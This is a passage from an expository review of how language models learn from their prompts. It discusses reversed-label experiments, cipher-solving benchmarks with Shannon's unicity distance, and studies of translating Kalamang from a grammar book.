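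Small models do respond to labels, sometimes too strongly. Liu had six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights classify short descriptions of dogs and cats after eight demonstrations. When all eight were labelled "cat", the models classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, against 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. An 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. The scores with eight "cat" labels are far below 50% because of the repeated label, not because the models learned a reversed rule.

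In another test, Liu labelled the descriptions with a random mixture of five nonsense words. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". A Bayesian learner that had seen only nonsense words after eight descriptions would also expect one after the ninth. It can learn nothing about dogs and cats from these labels, but they are good evidence about which words can serve as answers. Liu, however, considers the result inconsistent with Bayesian accounts, arguing that a learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense.

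These newer tests are weak evidence about the most capable models of 2026. Most of the reversal tests with published accuracies used open models with at most 12 billion weights. They also didn't let a model reason in writing before it answered, because Krishna Kumar took the first word after "Label:" and Bigelow and colleagues measured the probabilities of the label words. A current model that writes out its reasoning could first state that the labels are reversed and then apply that rule. Given what text-davinci-002 could already do, the leading models can probably reverse a pair of labels, but the Flan-PaLM results are a reason for doubt.

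### When the rule changes partway through

A prompt can also contain demonstrations that contradict each other. Kossen and colleagues gave models a run of correctly labelled demonstrations followed by an equally long run of reversed ones, and then tried the opposite order and a strict alternation. The models' answers leaned towards whichever rule came last. A learner that assumes one rule holds throughout, as in the simple Bayesian example, would treat the two kinds of demonstration as cancelling out, whatever their order. Favouring the latest rule would be sensible, though, for a learner that expects rules to change.

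A rule shown earlier in the prompt can still interfere with learning a new one. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small networks from scratch to predict the output of mathematical functions from examples in the prompt. During training, each prompt contained examples of a single function, either linear or quadratic. In the test, the researchers gave the networks up to 20 examples of a linear function, then examples of a quadratic one, and measured the error on a new input to the quadratic function. More linear examples before the switch led to larger errors. Further quadratic examples reduced the errors, but each one helped less than the one before.

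The order of training also mattered. Networks trained on linear functions first and quadratic ones afterwards recovered fastest on quadratic inputs, and those trained on both in random order were the least robust. Rød and colleagues caution that their results do not measure interference in large language models, which learn from text and have far more weights.

### How much of the skill is new

Examples with completely reversed labels, like those with arbitrary labels, may add only one bit of information to what the model already knows about the task. When text-davinci-002 gave the reversed answer to about 77% of the questions, nearly all of the ability it used came from its training.

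Several results support this objection. Pan and colleagues found that scores with digits as labels rose more slowly on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, than on sentiment analysis. If a model is poor at the underlying judgement, learning names for the answers does not help it much. Liu examined the internal computation of a one-billion-weight Llama model given demonstrations that all carried the same wrong label. Midway through the computation, the correct answer ranked above the wrong one in almost every case, and only the later stages replaced it with the label from the prompt. This shows that a model can use its existing competence first and have the prompt change only the final answer, although the experiment did not test reversed labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that different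 components of the network are responsible for recognising which labels are possible and for choosing among them.

To answer the objection, an experiment needs a task in which the grouping itself is new. Kossen and colleagues built one from private messages that two of them had written to each other. The model saw messages labeled by writer and had to identify who wrote a new one. Besides learning which label belongs to which person, it had to work out from the demonstrations how the two people's messages differ. All the models except one small Falcon model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. The model already has general knowledge of writing styles, and the grouping is presumed new because the messages were private, not because it was drawn at random. But the distinction between these two writers is very unlikely to have been in the model's weights.

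Wei and colleagues also tested a task further from familiar text, which was to sort lists of 16 numbers into two groups. A list's group depended on which side of a boundary in 16-dimensional space it fell, and the prompt gave 16 examples of each group without stating the boundary. The largest Codex model, from a family that OpenAI trained on computer code, was right about 69% of the time, 19 points better than guessing, while smaller ones beat guessing by at most 9 points. Chance alone typically shifts a score on 100 test questions by about 5 points, so luck could explain the smaller models' results but is unlikely to explain the largest model's. Even an ideal learner would make mistakes on this task, because 32 examples leave much of the boundary undetermined.

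## Solving ciphers whose key is new

New labels leave the text of a question readable, so a model can still apply what it knows about reviews, but a cipher changes the text itself. In a substitution cipher, each letter stands for another, and the key lists which stands for which. The plaintext is the original message, and the ciphertext is the enciphered one. A solver that has both for the same message needs much less prior knowledge than one that has only the ciphertext.

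### Two ways to find a key

Suppose a prompt shows the plaintext "the cat sat" next to its ciphertext "zbk vmz pmz". Lining them up reveals six entries of the key: *z* stands for *t*, *b* for *h*, *k* for *e*, *v* for *c*, *m* for *a* and *p* for *s*. The new ciphertext "pkmz" must then be "seat". This takes no knowledge of English and would work equally well on random letters. The method fails only when the new ciphertext contains a letter that is missing from the example pair. In "pmj", for example, the solver knows the word starts with "sa", but needs to know English to think of "sad", "saw" or "say", and needs more text to choose among them.

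With ciphertext alone, the solver has to rely on knowledge of English from the start. The letters *e*, *t*, *a* and *o* are the most common in English text, and *th* and *er* are among the most common pairs. The most frequent letter in a long ciphertext therefore probably stands for *e*, and a frequent three-letter word ending in that letter is probably "the". The solver tries these assignments, checks whether the rest of the text starts to look like words, and revises them if it doesn't.

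Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how much ciphertext determines the key. He called this length the unicity distance, and it is the source of the earlier figure of about 28 letters. A random permutation of the alphabet contains 88.4 bits, so there are 2<sup>88.4</sup> possible keys. The gap between the 4.7 bits of a random letter and the 1.5 of an English one is the redundancy *D* of English, about 3.2 bits per letter. Of the 2<sup>4.7*N*</sup> possible strings of *N* letters, only about 2<sup>1.5*N*</sup> are sensible English. A wrong key therefore has a chance of about 2<sup>−3.2*N*</sup> of turning the ciphertext into something sensible, and the expected number of wrong keys that do so is about

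$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-DN} = 2^{H(K)-DN}.$$

This number falls to one when the exponent is zero:

$$N = \frac{H(K)}{D} = \frac{88.4}{3.2} \approx 28.$$

With 20 letters of ciphertext, the formula estimates that about 22 million keys remain possible, although many of them differ only in letters that the text doesn't use and so give the same reading. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key works is roughly one in a trillion. Shannon compared his estimate with real puzzles and found that 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while 20 usually allowed several. The formula is less accurate for very short texts, because redundancy builds up over several letters. It estimates that less than two letters are enough to solve a Caesar cipher, but in Shannon's example, four letters still allowed two readings and it took a fifth to rule one out.

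Only one answer remains at the unicity distance, but finding it may still take a lot of work. The distance also depends on the plaintext's redundancy, *D*. If the plaintext is random letters, *D* is zero and no amount of ciphertext will reveal the key. To solve a cipher from ciphertext alone, a model must therefore combine the prompt with knowledge of the language from its weights, whereas a model that also has matching plaintext needs only the prompt and a procedure for looking up entries.

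Researchers have trained small networks on both versions of the problem. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained on prompts that paired plaintext with ciphertext under randomly drawn keys. The researchers compared it with two simple programs. Both looked up letters that the prompt had already shown, but one left the remaining letters blank and the other filled them in with the most common English letters not yet used. As the prompt got longer, the network's accuracy rose about as fast as the programs' and was slightly higher than both. Lookup can therefore account for most of its success. *ALICE* (2025) describes a network for ciphertext-only puzzles whose keys were not in its training data, and argues that a network that does well on them must have learned a general decryption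 algorithm. But training only on ciphers is a much more direct way to produce such an algorithm than pretraining on ordinary text.

### Replacing words with a fixed key

Fang and colleagues tested ordinary language models on a problem close to the ciphertext-only one. The prompt contained enciphered texts with their correct labels, but never the originals. The key replaced tokens instead of letters, again one for one. In one film review, "back to the tailor" became "Mil Swift the Inch", and "to" became "Swift" wherever else it appeared in the prompt. The comparison version replaced the same tokens, but with a new random substitute for each occurrence.

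The difficulty depends on the shuffle rate, which is the share of the vocabulary that the key replaces. At a low rate, nearly all the text remains readable, so a key makes little difference. At a high rate, so little remains readable that the task is nearly impossible even with a consistent key. On Amazon reviews, the fixed key had the largest advantage over noise when it replaced 40% to 60% of the vocabulary.

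Language models tend to handle common tokens better than rare ones, so the researchers sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped tokens only within a group. They left punctuation and spaces alone and gave the models no instructions. For each test question, they chose demonstrations that contained the same replaced tokens, as far as the number of demonstrations allowed. Otherwise, a substitute could appear for the first time in the test question, and even a perfect solver would have little evidence of what it stood for. Choosing demonstrations at random produced similar but less stable trends.

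The main tests used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights and four datasets. On SST-2 and Amazon reviews of beauty products, the model classifies a text as positive or negative. On HellaSwag, it picks which of four continuations fits a passage, and on WinoGrande, it picks which of two options fills a blank. The table gives accuracy with 20 demonstrations, first with noise and then with the fixed key, averaged over three runs.

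| Dataset (shuffle rate) | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | OLMo | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

On the two review datasets, the fixed key raised every model's accuracy, by 3 to 7.6 points. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained 9.5 points, the largest difference in the table, and OLMo gained 0.2. On WinoGrande, the differences for Qwen and OLMo were not statistically significant. Gemma gained nothing on HellaSwag or WinoGrande. Fang and colleagues report OLMo's gain on HellaSwag as significant, with a p-value that rounds to zero, but 0.2 points is about six answers over three runs of 1,000 questions, too few to produce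 such a value. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag was also close to the 25% that guessing would give.

The researchers suspected that HellaSwag and WinoGrande were too complex for the models to solve the cipher at the same time. They tried replacing only nouns, which should make the cipher easier. The Llama model's gain fell from 2.2 to 1.5 points on HellaSwag but rose from 1.8 to 2.4 on WinoGrande.

More demonstrations helped most on Amazon reviews. With five demonstrations, the Llama model scored 4.7 points higher with the fixed key than with noise, and with 50 it scored 10.1 points higher, reaching 82.6%. On HellaSwag, the fixed key's advantage shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8, and on WinoGrande it never reached 2 points.

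A larger model did not clearly benefit more from the key. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had an average advantage of 4.1 points on Amazon reviews, compared with 7.1 for the 8-billion-weight version, and slightly larger advantages than the smaller model on the other three datasets. This differs from the experiments with digits as labels, in which large models learned much more than small ones. The difference may be because a larger model can infer more from the words that the key leaves unchanged. One enciphered film review still contained the words "hope", "poised", "career" and "filmmaker", which are enough to reasonably guess that the review is positive. With 20 demonstrations, the larger Llama model classified 77.7% of the Amazon reviews correctly even with noise, 13 points more than the smaller one.

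### Deciphering a word or learning what goes with it

Fang and colleagues regard the size of the advantage over noise as secondary. They argue that the advantage is small because enciphering a task makes it harder, and that its small size doesn't imply in-context learning is weak. The key is very large. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a shuffle rate of 60% replaces about 77,000. Twenty short reviews can contain only a small fraction of these, so even an ideal solver would have to leave many words undeciphered.

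The model could also gain an advantage without deciphering anything. Suppose the key turns "broken" into "lamp", and three demonstrations containing "lamp" are labelled "negative". The model can then label another review containing "lamp" as negative without working out which word "lamp" replaced. The researchers' choice of demonstrations makes this easier, because many of the replaced words in the test review also occur in the labelled examples. With noise, the substitutes are different each time, so the model doesn't have this clue.

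Matching "lamp" to a label would still count as learning from the prompt, since nothing in training connects the word with bad reviews. But the model would have learned only which of two labels the word goes with, which is far less than recovering a vocabulary. The results are consistent with this explanation, because the advantage is most reliable on reviews, where a single word often reveals the label. In WinoGrande the answer is the number of an option, and no word is particularly associated with "1" or "2". The comparison is not fair, though, since the key replaced only 10% of the vocabulary in WinoGrande.

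Matching words to labels can't easily explain Qwen's large gain on HellaSwag, where the answers are also option numbers. But a fixed key also preserves repetition within a question. In one item, "piano" became "titled" in both the passage and some of the possible continuations. A model could prefer a continuation that contains "titled" because the passage does, without using the demonstrations. Noise would usually give each "piano" a different substitute, hiding the connection.

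Fang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the 8-billion-weight Llama model. A network computes its output in successive stages, called layers. The logit lens treats the result after a layer as if it were the final one, which gives a ranking of possible next tokens at that point. They replaced 30 common words with 30 others and looked at the rankings just before each replaced word. At first, the original word ranked above its substitute. After the substitute had appeared several times, it overtook the original in the deeper layers. This trend did not appear with noise.

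The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher, though they describe the trend as weak. But a word's ranking could also rise just because the word had already appeared several times. Language models contain a circuit that favours continuations seen earlier in the prompt, and there was little for it to copy in the noise version, where each substitute came from a pool of 570 words and so seldom recurred. The evidence of deciphering would be stronger if the substitute for "school" rose only where "school" would fit, and not where other words had been replaced. A simpler test would be to ask the model to decipher a sentence, which it couldn't do just by associating words with labels.

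### Familiar shifts and likely sentences

Most tests that ask for the plaintext have used Caesar ciphers. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on all 25 shifts. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13, but less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

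These three shifts are also the most common in a large collection of web text that the researchers searched. A shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. The arithmetic cannot explain the results, because counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three, yet GPT-4 scored only 2% with a shift of 2. Poor spelling cannot explain them either, since GPT-4 spelled almost every word correctly in a separate test. It seems to have learned three particular mappings far better than the general rule. This supports the view that prompting brings out what is already in the weights, at least for that model when it answered directly. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that rare tasks are harder for language models, and noted that other ways of prompting could raise the scores.

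Accuracy also depended on the plaintext. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary news sentences, but only 13% of sentences in which the researchers had replaced some words with unlikely ones and scrambled the order. Many errors were fluent English. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" enciphered with a shift of 12, GPT-4 wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

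McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The best plaintext is the one that maximises

$$p(\text{ciphertext} \mid \text{plaintext})\; p(\text{plaintext}).$$

If the shift is known, the first factor is zero for every plaintext except the right one, so the second factor should not matter. But a model that applies the shift imprecisely gives some probability to several plaintexts, and then tends to choose the one most likely as English. This preference is necessary when the key is unknown, but it causes errors when the key is known and the message is unusual.

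Reasoning in writing reduced these problems in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), but accuracy remained far from perfect. Some prompts made a model decode one letter at a time. Another version supplied each letter's position in the alphabet, so the model only had to subtract and look up the result.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an early model trained specifically to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that it decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely ones. On likely sentences, it did about as well with a shift of 12 as with the far more common shift of 13. On less likely sentences, it did worse with the shift of 12. It also wrote much longer reasoning for that shift, even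 when its accuracy was the same. Its results are still much more like those of a general rule than GPT-4's were. A latent procedure can work on keys that the model has rarely or never practised, but it may be less reliable on them.

### Inferring the rule from examples

In a Caesar test that states the shift, the model only has to apply a rule. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) left out the rule and gave models three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, followed by a new ciphertext to decode. They enciphered 262 texts in nine ways, making 2,358 problems. The texts resemble private records and average 134 characters. Some contain passport numbers or similar details, which a model can't guess from its knowledge of English.

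Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the 18 models tested, with 45.1% of its answers correct. OpenAI's o1, the successor to o1-preview, scored 40.6%, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, scored 25.9%. Several open models without special training in reasoning scored below 1%. A low score does not mean that a model failed to find the rule, because a single wrong character makes an answer wrong. A model that decoded each character correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get a text of average length entirely right only about 26% of the time.

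Most of the nine methods are standard ones, such as a shift of 13 or writing the text backwards, which a model may recognise from its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 83% of the problems that used the shift of 13. Li and colleagues also devised three methods, which are more relevant here. One changes each character according to whether its numerical code is odd or even, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58% of those problems. On another, o1 solved 50% and Claude only 5%. But that method was inspired by a puzzle that OpenAI had published to demonstrate o1, so o1 may have had practice with something similar. Success on the invented methods is also weaker evidence than success with a random key, because the researchers built the methods from familiar operations.

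All the models did badly on the Vigenère cipher, in which a keyword determines a different shift for each successive letter. The best, o1, scored 7%. The prompt contained enough information to find the keyword, because subtracting each plaintext letter from the matching ciphertext letter gives the sequence of shifts, which repeats with the length of the keyword. The models must therefore have had trouble carrying out this procedure or recognising that it applies.

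In other tests, a model could more easily succeed by relying on what it saw in training. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives the example of "The only limit is your imagination", enciphered with a shift of 3. Caesar used that shift and the sentence is a cliché, so a correct answer is weak evidence of learning from the prompt. The same paper cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and similar models unscrambled 77% of simple ciphers. McCoy and colleagues found much lower scores for rare shifts, which suggests that such a figure can depend heavily on the choice of key.

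*Rashid* (2026) reports a harder test, in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution without knowing the original language. Even when told to decipher the text, it scored below 5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many word sequences match a reference text. Its average score on chrF, which compares character sequences, was 23, slightly below the 26 it got when the prompt contained only the input. The output was mostly unrelated text. *Rashid* concludes that models are very unlikely to decipher text covertly when the prompt presents it as a new language, which matters for experiments that use ciphers to disguise real languages.

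A solver who doesn't know the language of the message needs only slightly more ciphertext. If there are 100 equally likely languages, identifying the right one takes 6.6 bits of information, which about two more letters would provide at 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter. This assumes that the solver knows the statistics of all 100 languages, which is doubtful for a language model if some of them have little text on the web. The search also becomes much longer, because the solver may have to try the letter frequencies of many languages before finding a fit.

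A model could run code to do such a search instead of doing it in its written reasoning. McCoy and colleagues suggested adding a component that runs Python code, which would carry out exact steps without a bias towards likely text. Programs have long solved substitution ciphers by trying keys and scoring the results with letter statistics. A model that wrote and ran such a program would draw on its training for the method and the statistics, and would work out the key from the ciphertext in the prompt. The models tested in CipherBank had no such tool, and all of them date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do.

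## Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language with around 130 speakers, most of whom live on the largest of the Karas Islands in eastern Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published a Kalamang dictionary in 2020 and a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. Apart from this work, there is almost no Kalamang on the web. Unlike a randomly drawn cipher key, Kalamang is not guaranteed to be new to a model, so the test depends on how much of the language the model already learned in training.

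### The benchmark

Garrett Tanzer, Visser and colleagues built a test called Machine Translation from One Book around the grammar. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper on handling long prompts that reuses the test, lists its materials as the grammar, 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and a bilingual word list. The test also includes extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens for models that can't take in the whole book. The prompt contains some or all of this material, followed by a sentence to translate into English or Kalamang. Each direction has 50 test sentences.

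A program scores the answers by comparing them with a reference translation. The original test used chrF, which counts runs of up to six characters. If *P* is the share of the runs in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the model's translation, the score is

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

The formula gives more weight to *R*, so leaving something out lowers the score more than adding something. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of words, so it partly accounts for word order. Two unrelated English sentences usually score above zero on both measures because they share many letters and short words. A model without any Kalamang material typically scores 11 to 13 on chrF++ when translating into English, mostly with fluent sentences unrelated to the original.

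In 2024, Google used the test to evaluate Gemini 1.5, a family of models that could take in the whole book at once. It compared the results with those of a human learner. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) criticised this comparison in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*. The learner was not fluent in Kalamang, but rated both their own translations and the model's. They may also have kept learning from the test sentences while translating them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how close the model came to matching a human learner.

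### What a translator has to find

One of the grammar's examples shows what the task involves. Linguists print a gloss under such examples to give the meaning or function of each part of each word.

| ma | sontum | leng-et=at | merengguen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SG | person | village-NMLZ=OBJ | gather |

The translation is "He gathered the village people." A dictionary can give the meanings of *ma* (he or she), *sontum* (person), *leng* (village) and *merengguen* (gather). But in ordinary text the third word is written *lengetat*, without the hyphen and the equals sign, and a translator may well not find it there. The grammar explains both endings. The suffix *-et*, glossed NMLZ, turns "village" into "villager", and *=at* attaches to the last word of the object. The villagers are therefore being gathered, and *ma* refers to the person gathering them.

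The rest of the translation depends on more general rules. In Kalamang, the verb follows its object, there are no articles, and nouns have no regular plural marking, according to a short grammar sketch in *An Incomplete Loop* (2024), a paper on reasoning in language models. The translator therefore has to add "the" and decide that there was more than one villager. The sentence also doesn't show whether "he" or "she" did the gathering. The translator fills in these details using English and common sense, both of which a language model has in its weights.

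A translator could also learn *=at* without reading the rule. Another sentence in the book, *Bal se sorat koraru*, means "The dog has bitten the fish." Anyone who knows that *sor* means "fish" can see that the word has an extra *-at* here, and a few more sentences like this would suggest that the ending marks objects. Translated sentences show vocabulary, word order and endings together, so a reader who has enough of them may gain little from an explanation.

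### Translated sentences and explanations

Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book helps a model. They separated the book's translated examples and word pairs from its explanations, which make up over 80% of the text. They also combined the two test sets into a single set of 100 sentences, which the models translated in both directions. The main model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of Gemini 1.5. The table gives its chrF++ scores.

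| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Five similar sentence pairs for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 further sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples as with the whole book, but its translations into Kalamang scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book. Aycock and colleagues put the benefit of the explanations at only 0.7 points, because they compared the whole book with a version of the examples that set out each gloss neatly, which scored 33.7. Into English, that version scored 32.8, which was 1.6 points below the whole book. The estimated benefit ranges from slightly below zero to 3.6 points, depending on the format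 of the examples and the direction of translation. More than 90% of people agree that one system is better only when the chrF scores differ by about 3 points or more, so most of these differences are too small to matter.

The best prompts also added a word list and more sentence pairs. With only the book's sentence pairs in place of the whole book, these prompts scored 40.7 into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. Even these scores are modest, since Gemini scored far higher without any help when the researchers put the test sentences into Dutch, German, French and Spanish.

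One test sentence means "After planing, I use the panggut to chop the keel." Without help, Gemini translated it as "The young man is very strong." With the explanations alone, it wrote "Desi is already here and she is asking for a drink." With the examples, it wrote "After planing, I again cut the keel", and with the whole book, "After I planed, I went to cut the keel." The last two translations omit the panggut, a tool, but keep most of the meaning.

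Explanations alone still raised the scores by 11.6 and 14.8 points, partly because they contain Kalamang words. For example, the passage on *-et* translates *leng* and *lenget*. The explanations contained 35% of the distinct Kalamang words in the test translations, the examples 41% and the whole book 46%.

Across 17 kinds of prompt, coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues concluded that the explanations help by adding vocabulary and have no significant benefit beyond that. The correlation is less conclusive than it looks, because several prompts had zero coverage and very low scores, which makes any straight line fit better. In addition, coverage for translation into English counts English words, which the model already knows, so it is at best a rough guide to how much translated material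 the prompt contains.

Coverage also doesn't measure how easily a model can find the right example. A prompt with all of the book's sentence pairs covered 46% of the Kalamang test words and scored 26.6. A prompt with five similar pairs for each word of the test sentence covered the same 46% and scored 38.9, though it was about one-eighteenth as long. The model evidently had trouble finding the relevant pairs among more than a thousand.

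After fine-tuning, a much smaller model came close to Gemini at translating into Kalamang. The researchers trained a version of NLLB, a translation model for 200 languages, on the book's sentence pairs. This version had 1.3 billion weights, and training took an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, 0.2 points below Gemini with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, 5.8 points below. The result is useful to anyone choosing an inexpensive way to translate a rare language, but it is weak evidence about learning from a prompt, because fine-tuning stores the sentences' content in the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemini on the same sentence pairs, it scored 20.2 and 19.3, less than with the pairs in its prompt.

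### Tasks that need grammar

Translation may be a poor test of whether a model has understood a grammar, since a reader can often work out the meaning from the words. Aycock and colleagues therefore added two tasks. In one, Gemini had to tell a Kalamang sentence from a copy with some or all of its words in a different order, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. In all versions of the task, Gemini did at least as well with the book's translated examples as with the whole book, and up to 18 percentage points better than with the explanations alone. Accuracy rose by up to 3 more points when Gemini was also given a list of grammatical features from Grambank, a database that records, for instance, whether a language has definite articles.

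The other task was to gloss a Kalamang sentence. With the explanations alone, Gemini got 21.0% of the word parts right, compared with 40.1% for the whole book, 45.4% for the examples and 46.1% for the examples with the feature list. The researchers concluded that models can use grammatical information when the task requires it and the information is in a convenient form. The reordering task gives this some support, but in glossing the feature list added less than one percentage point on a test of 447 words, or a handful of correct answers.

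The model glossed less accurately when its prompt contained the whole book than when it contained only the book's examples, even though the other 80,000 tokens were explanations of the kind linguists write for glossing. The examples already gave the model plenty of finished glosses to imitate, and the explanations may mainly have made the examples harder to find.

### What the criticism leaves standing

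Aycock and colleagues' experiments tested which part of the grammar book is useful, though their paper's title could suggest that models don't learn Kalamang from the prompt at all. The examples, the explanations and the word list were all in the prompt, and with any of them Gemini scored at least twice as high as without help. Even if the model ignored every explanation, it must have got the Kalamang vocabulary from the prompt.

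The book could in theory have reminded Gemini of Kalamang it had seen in training. Low scores without help don't rule this out, but a model that was only being reminded should also be able to translate words missing from its prompt. In one test sentence, someone's family has a hundred coconut leaf stems. Given only the explanations, Gemini wrote "The Kalamang people have one hundred walorkawat", leaving the word for the stems untranslated. In another, it relied on Indonesian, which it did know, and translated *Camat* as "District Officer", although the word was a person's name in that sentence.

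Prior knowledge of Indonesian can help a model as well as mislead it. Kalamang has borrowed from Indonesian, and one test sentence contains *untuk* and *kalo*, Indonesian for "for" and "when". A model may therefore already know some of the words in the test, but the scores without help show that such words help only a little.

Results for better-known languages also suggest that the Kalamang grammar book supplied new information. For Nepali, which Gemini could already translate, adding a grammar to the prompt raised the score only from 42.5 to 42.6 points. For Guarani, it lowered the score from 26.6 to 22.2. A grammar book helps most when the model knows little of the language, although the Nepali book was also much shorter than the Kalamang one.

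The weights still contribute a great deal. A simple program that replaces each word with its nearest dictionary entry scored 18.2 when translating into English, while Gemini with the word list scored 27.9. Both had the word list, so the extra nearly 10 points came from how the model used it, such as by guessing what a row of words was likely to mean as an English sentence.

### Reruns with newer models

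*Back to School* (2024) extended the method to 16 languages. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) review the results in *Speaking of Language* and report chrF++ scores between 25 and 55 for translating Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang into English with dictionary entries and a full grammar. They call such translations "almost usable". Chuvash and Dogri have far more speakers than Kalamang, and models have probably seen some of both in training, so only part of this range is evidence about translating an unknown language.

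*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026) ran the original Kalamang test on two small open models. For each sentence, the prompt contained two dictionary entries per word, a few similar sentence pairs and two passages from the grammar. This material raised the chrF score for translation into Kalamang from 14.7 to 25.6 for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, and from 14.9 to 20.1 for a Llama model with 3 billion. After reinforcement learning on other languages, the Qwen model scored 34.6 with the material but only 16.9 without it.

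To find out which material helped, the researchers repeated that training and testing, leaving out one part of the prompt each time. The table shows how many chrF points the Qwen model lost without each part.

| Part left out | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Sentence pairs | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| Grammar passages | 1.5 | 0.2 |

These results agree with those of Aycock and colleagues, but they are not a fair test of a grammar. The program chose the two passages whose characters most closely matched the sentence. A passage that explains *=at* may share few characters with a sentence that requires it, so the model may often have received the wrong rule.

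In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 500 sentences from the grammar book. Their chrF++ scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the test sets differ. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 into English, and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored 11.3. With sections of the grammar in its prompt, Gemini scored 27.8. Fine-tuning it on several hundred of the book's sentence pairs raised its score only to 12.7, so prompting worked better than fine-tuning in this experiment too. Since the test sentences come from the same book, the gain from prompting is evidence of learning to translate only if the sections didn't already contain the translations.

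The same method improved translation only slightly for two other languages. Sections of a grammar raised Gemini's score from 22.3 to 23.5 for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect in Switzerland, and from 10.5 to 11.2 for Mandan, a Siouan language in the United States. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar helps most when a model has no prior knowledge of the language. This would explain the small gain for Tuatschin, which resembles better-documented Romansh varieties, but not the one for Mandan, since the models had no more prior knowledge of Mandan than of Kalamang. Mandan packs much more information into each word. Its grammar also has no glossary, so the sections may not have given the model enough vocabulary.

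### Making the rules easier to use

A grammar written for linguists may be a poor set of instructions for a translator. Visser wrote hers to describe Kalamang, not to teach it, and a translator has to find the relevant rule before applying it. *Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied these two steps separately for Zhuang, a language of southern China, using individual rules and sentences to which they apply. Finding the right rule was a major bottleneck. This fits the Kalamang results, in which a few well-chosen sentence pairs worked better than the whole book.

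Ravikumar and colleagues also rewrote the rules as computer code and report that this improved both steps. For example, the Kalamang object rule could become a function that checks whether a noun phrase is the object and, if so, adds *at* to its last word. This makes the condition and the action explicit, whereas a grammar may spread them over several paragraphs. However, experts had to write the code by hand.

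Ravikumar and colleagues automated this step for Kalamang. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted 399 rules from the grammar and turned them into short functions. With such rules in the prompt, it scored 25.3, compared with 11.3 without help, but this was 2.4 points below its score with the original sections. Each section could include up to two translated examples, which may explain why the sections did better. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because a rule's description can include words and their meanings.

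Another approach is to guide the model through the grammatical analysis of each sentence. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Xibe, a language of northwest China, and Chintang, a language of Nepal. A program took sentences whose grammatical structure people had already annotated and wrote out an analysis of each, building from single words to larger phrases and leaving blanks for the meanings. The model filled in the blanks and then translated the sentence. A comparison prompt gave the model the same dictionary entries and the relevant rules as a plain list.

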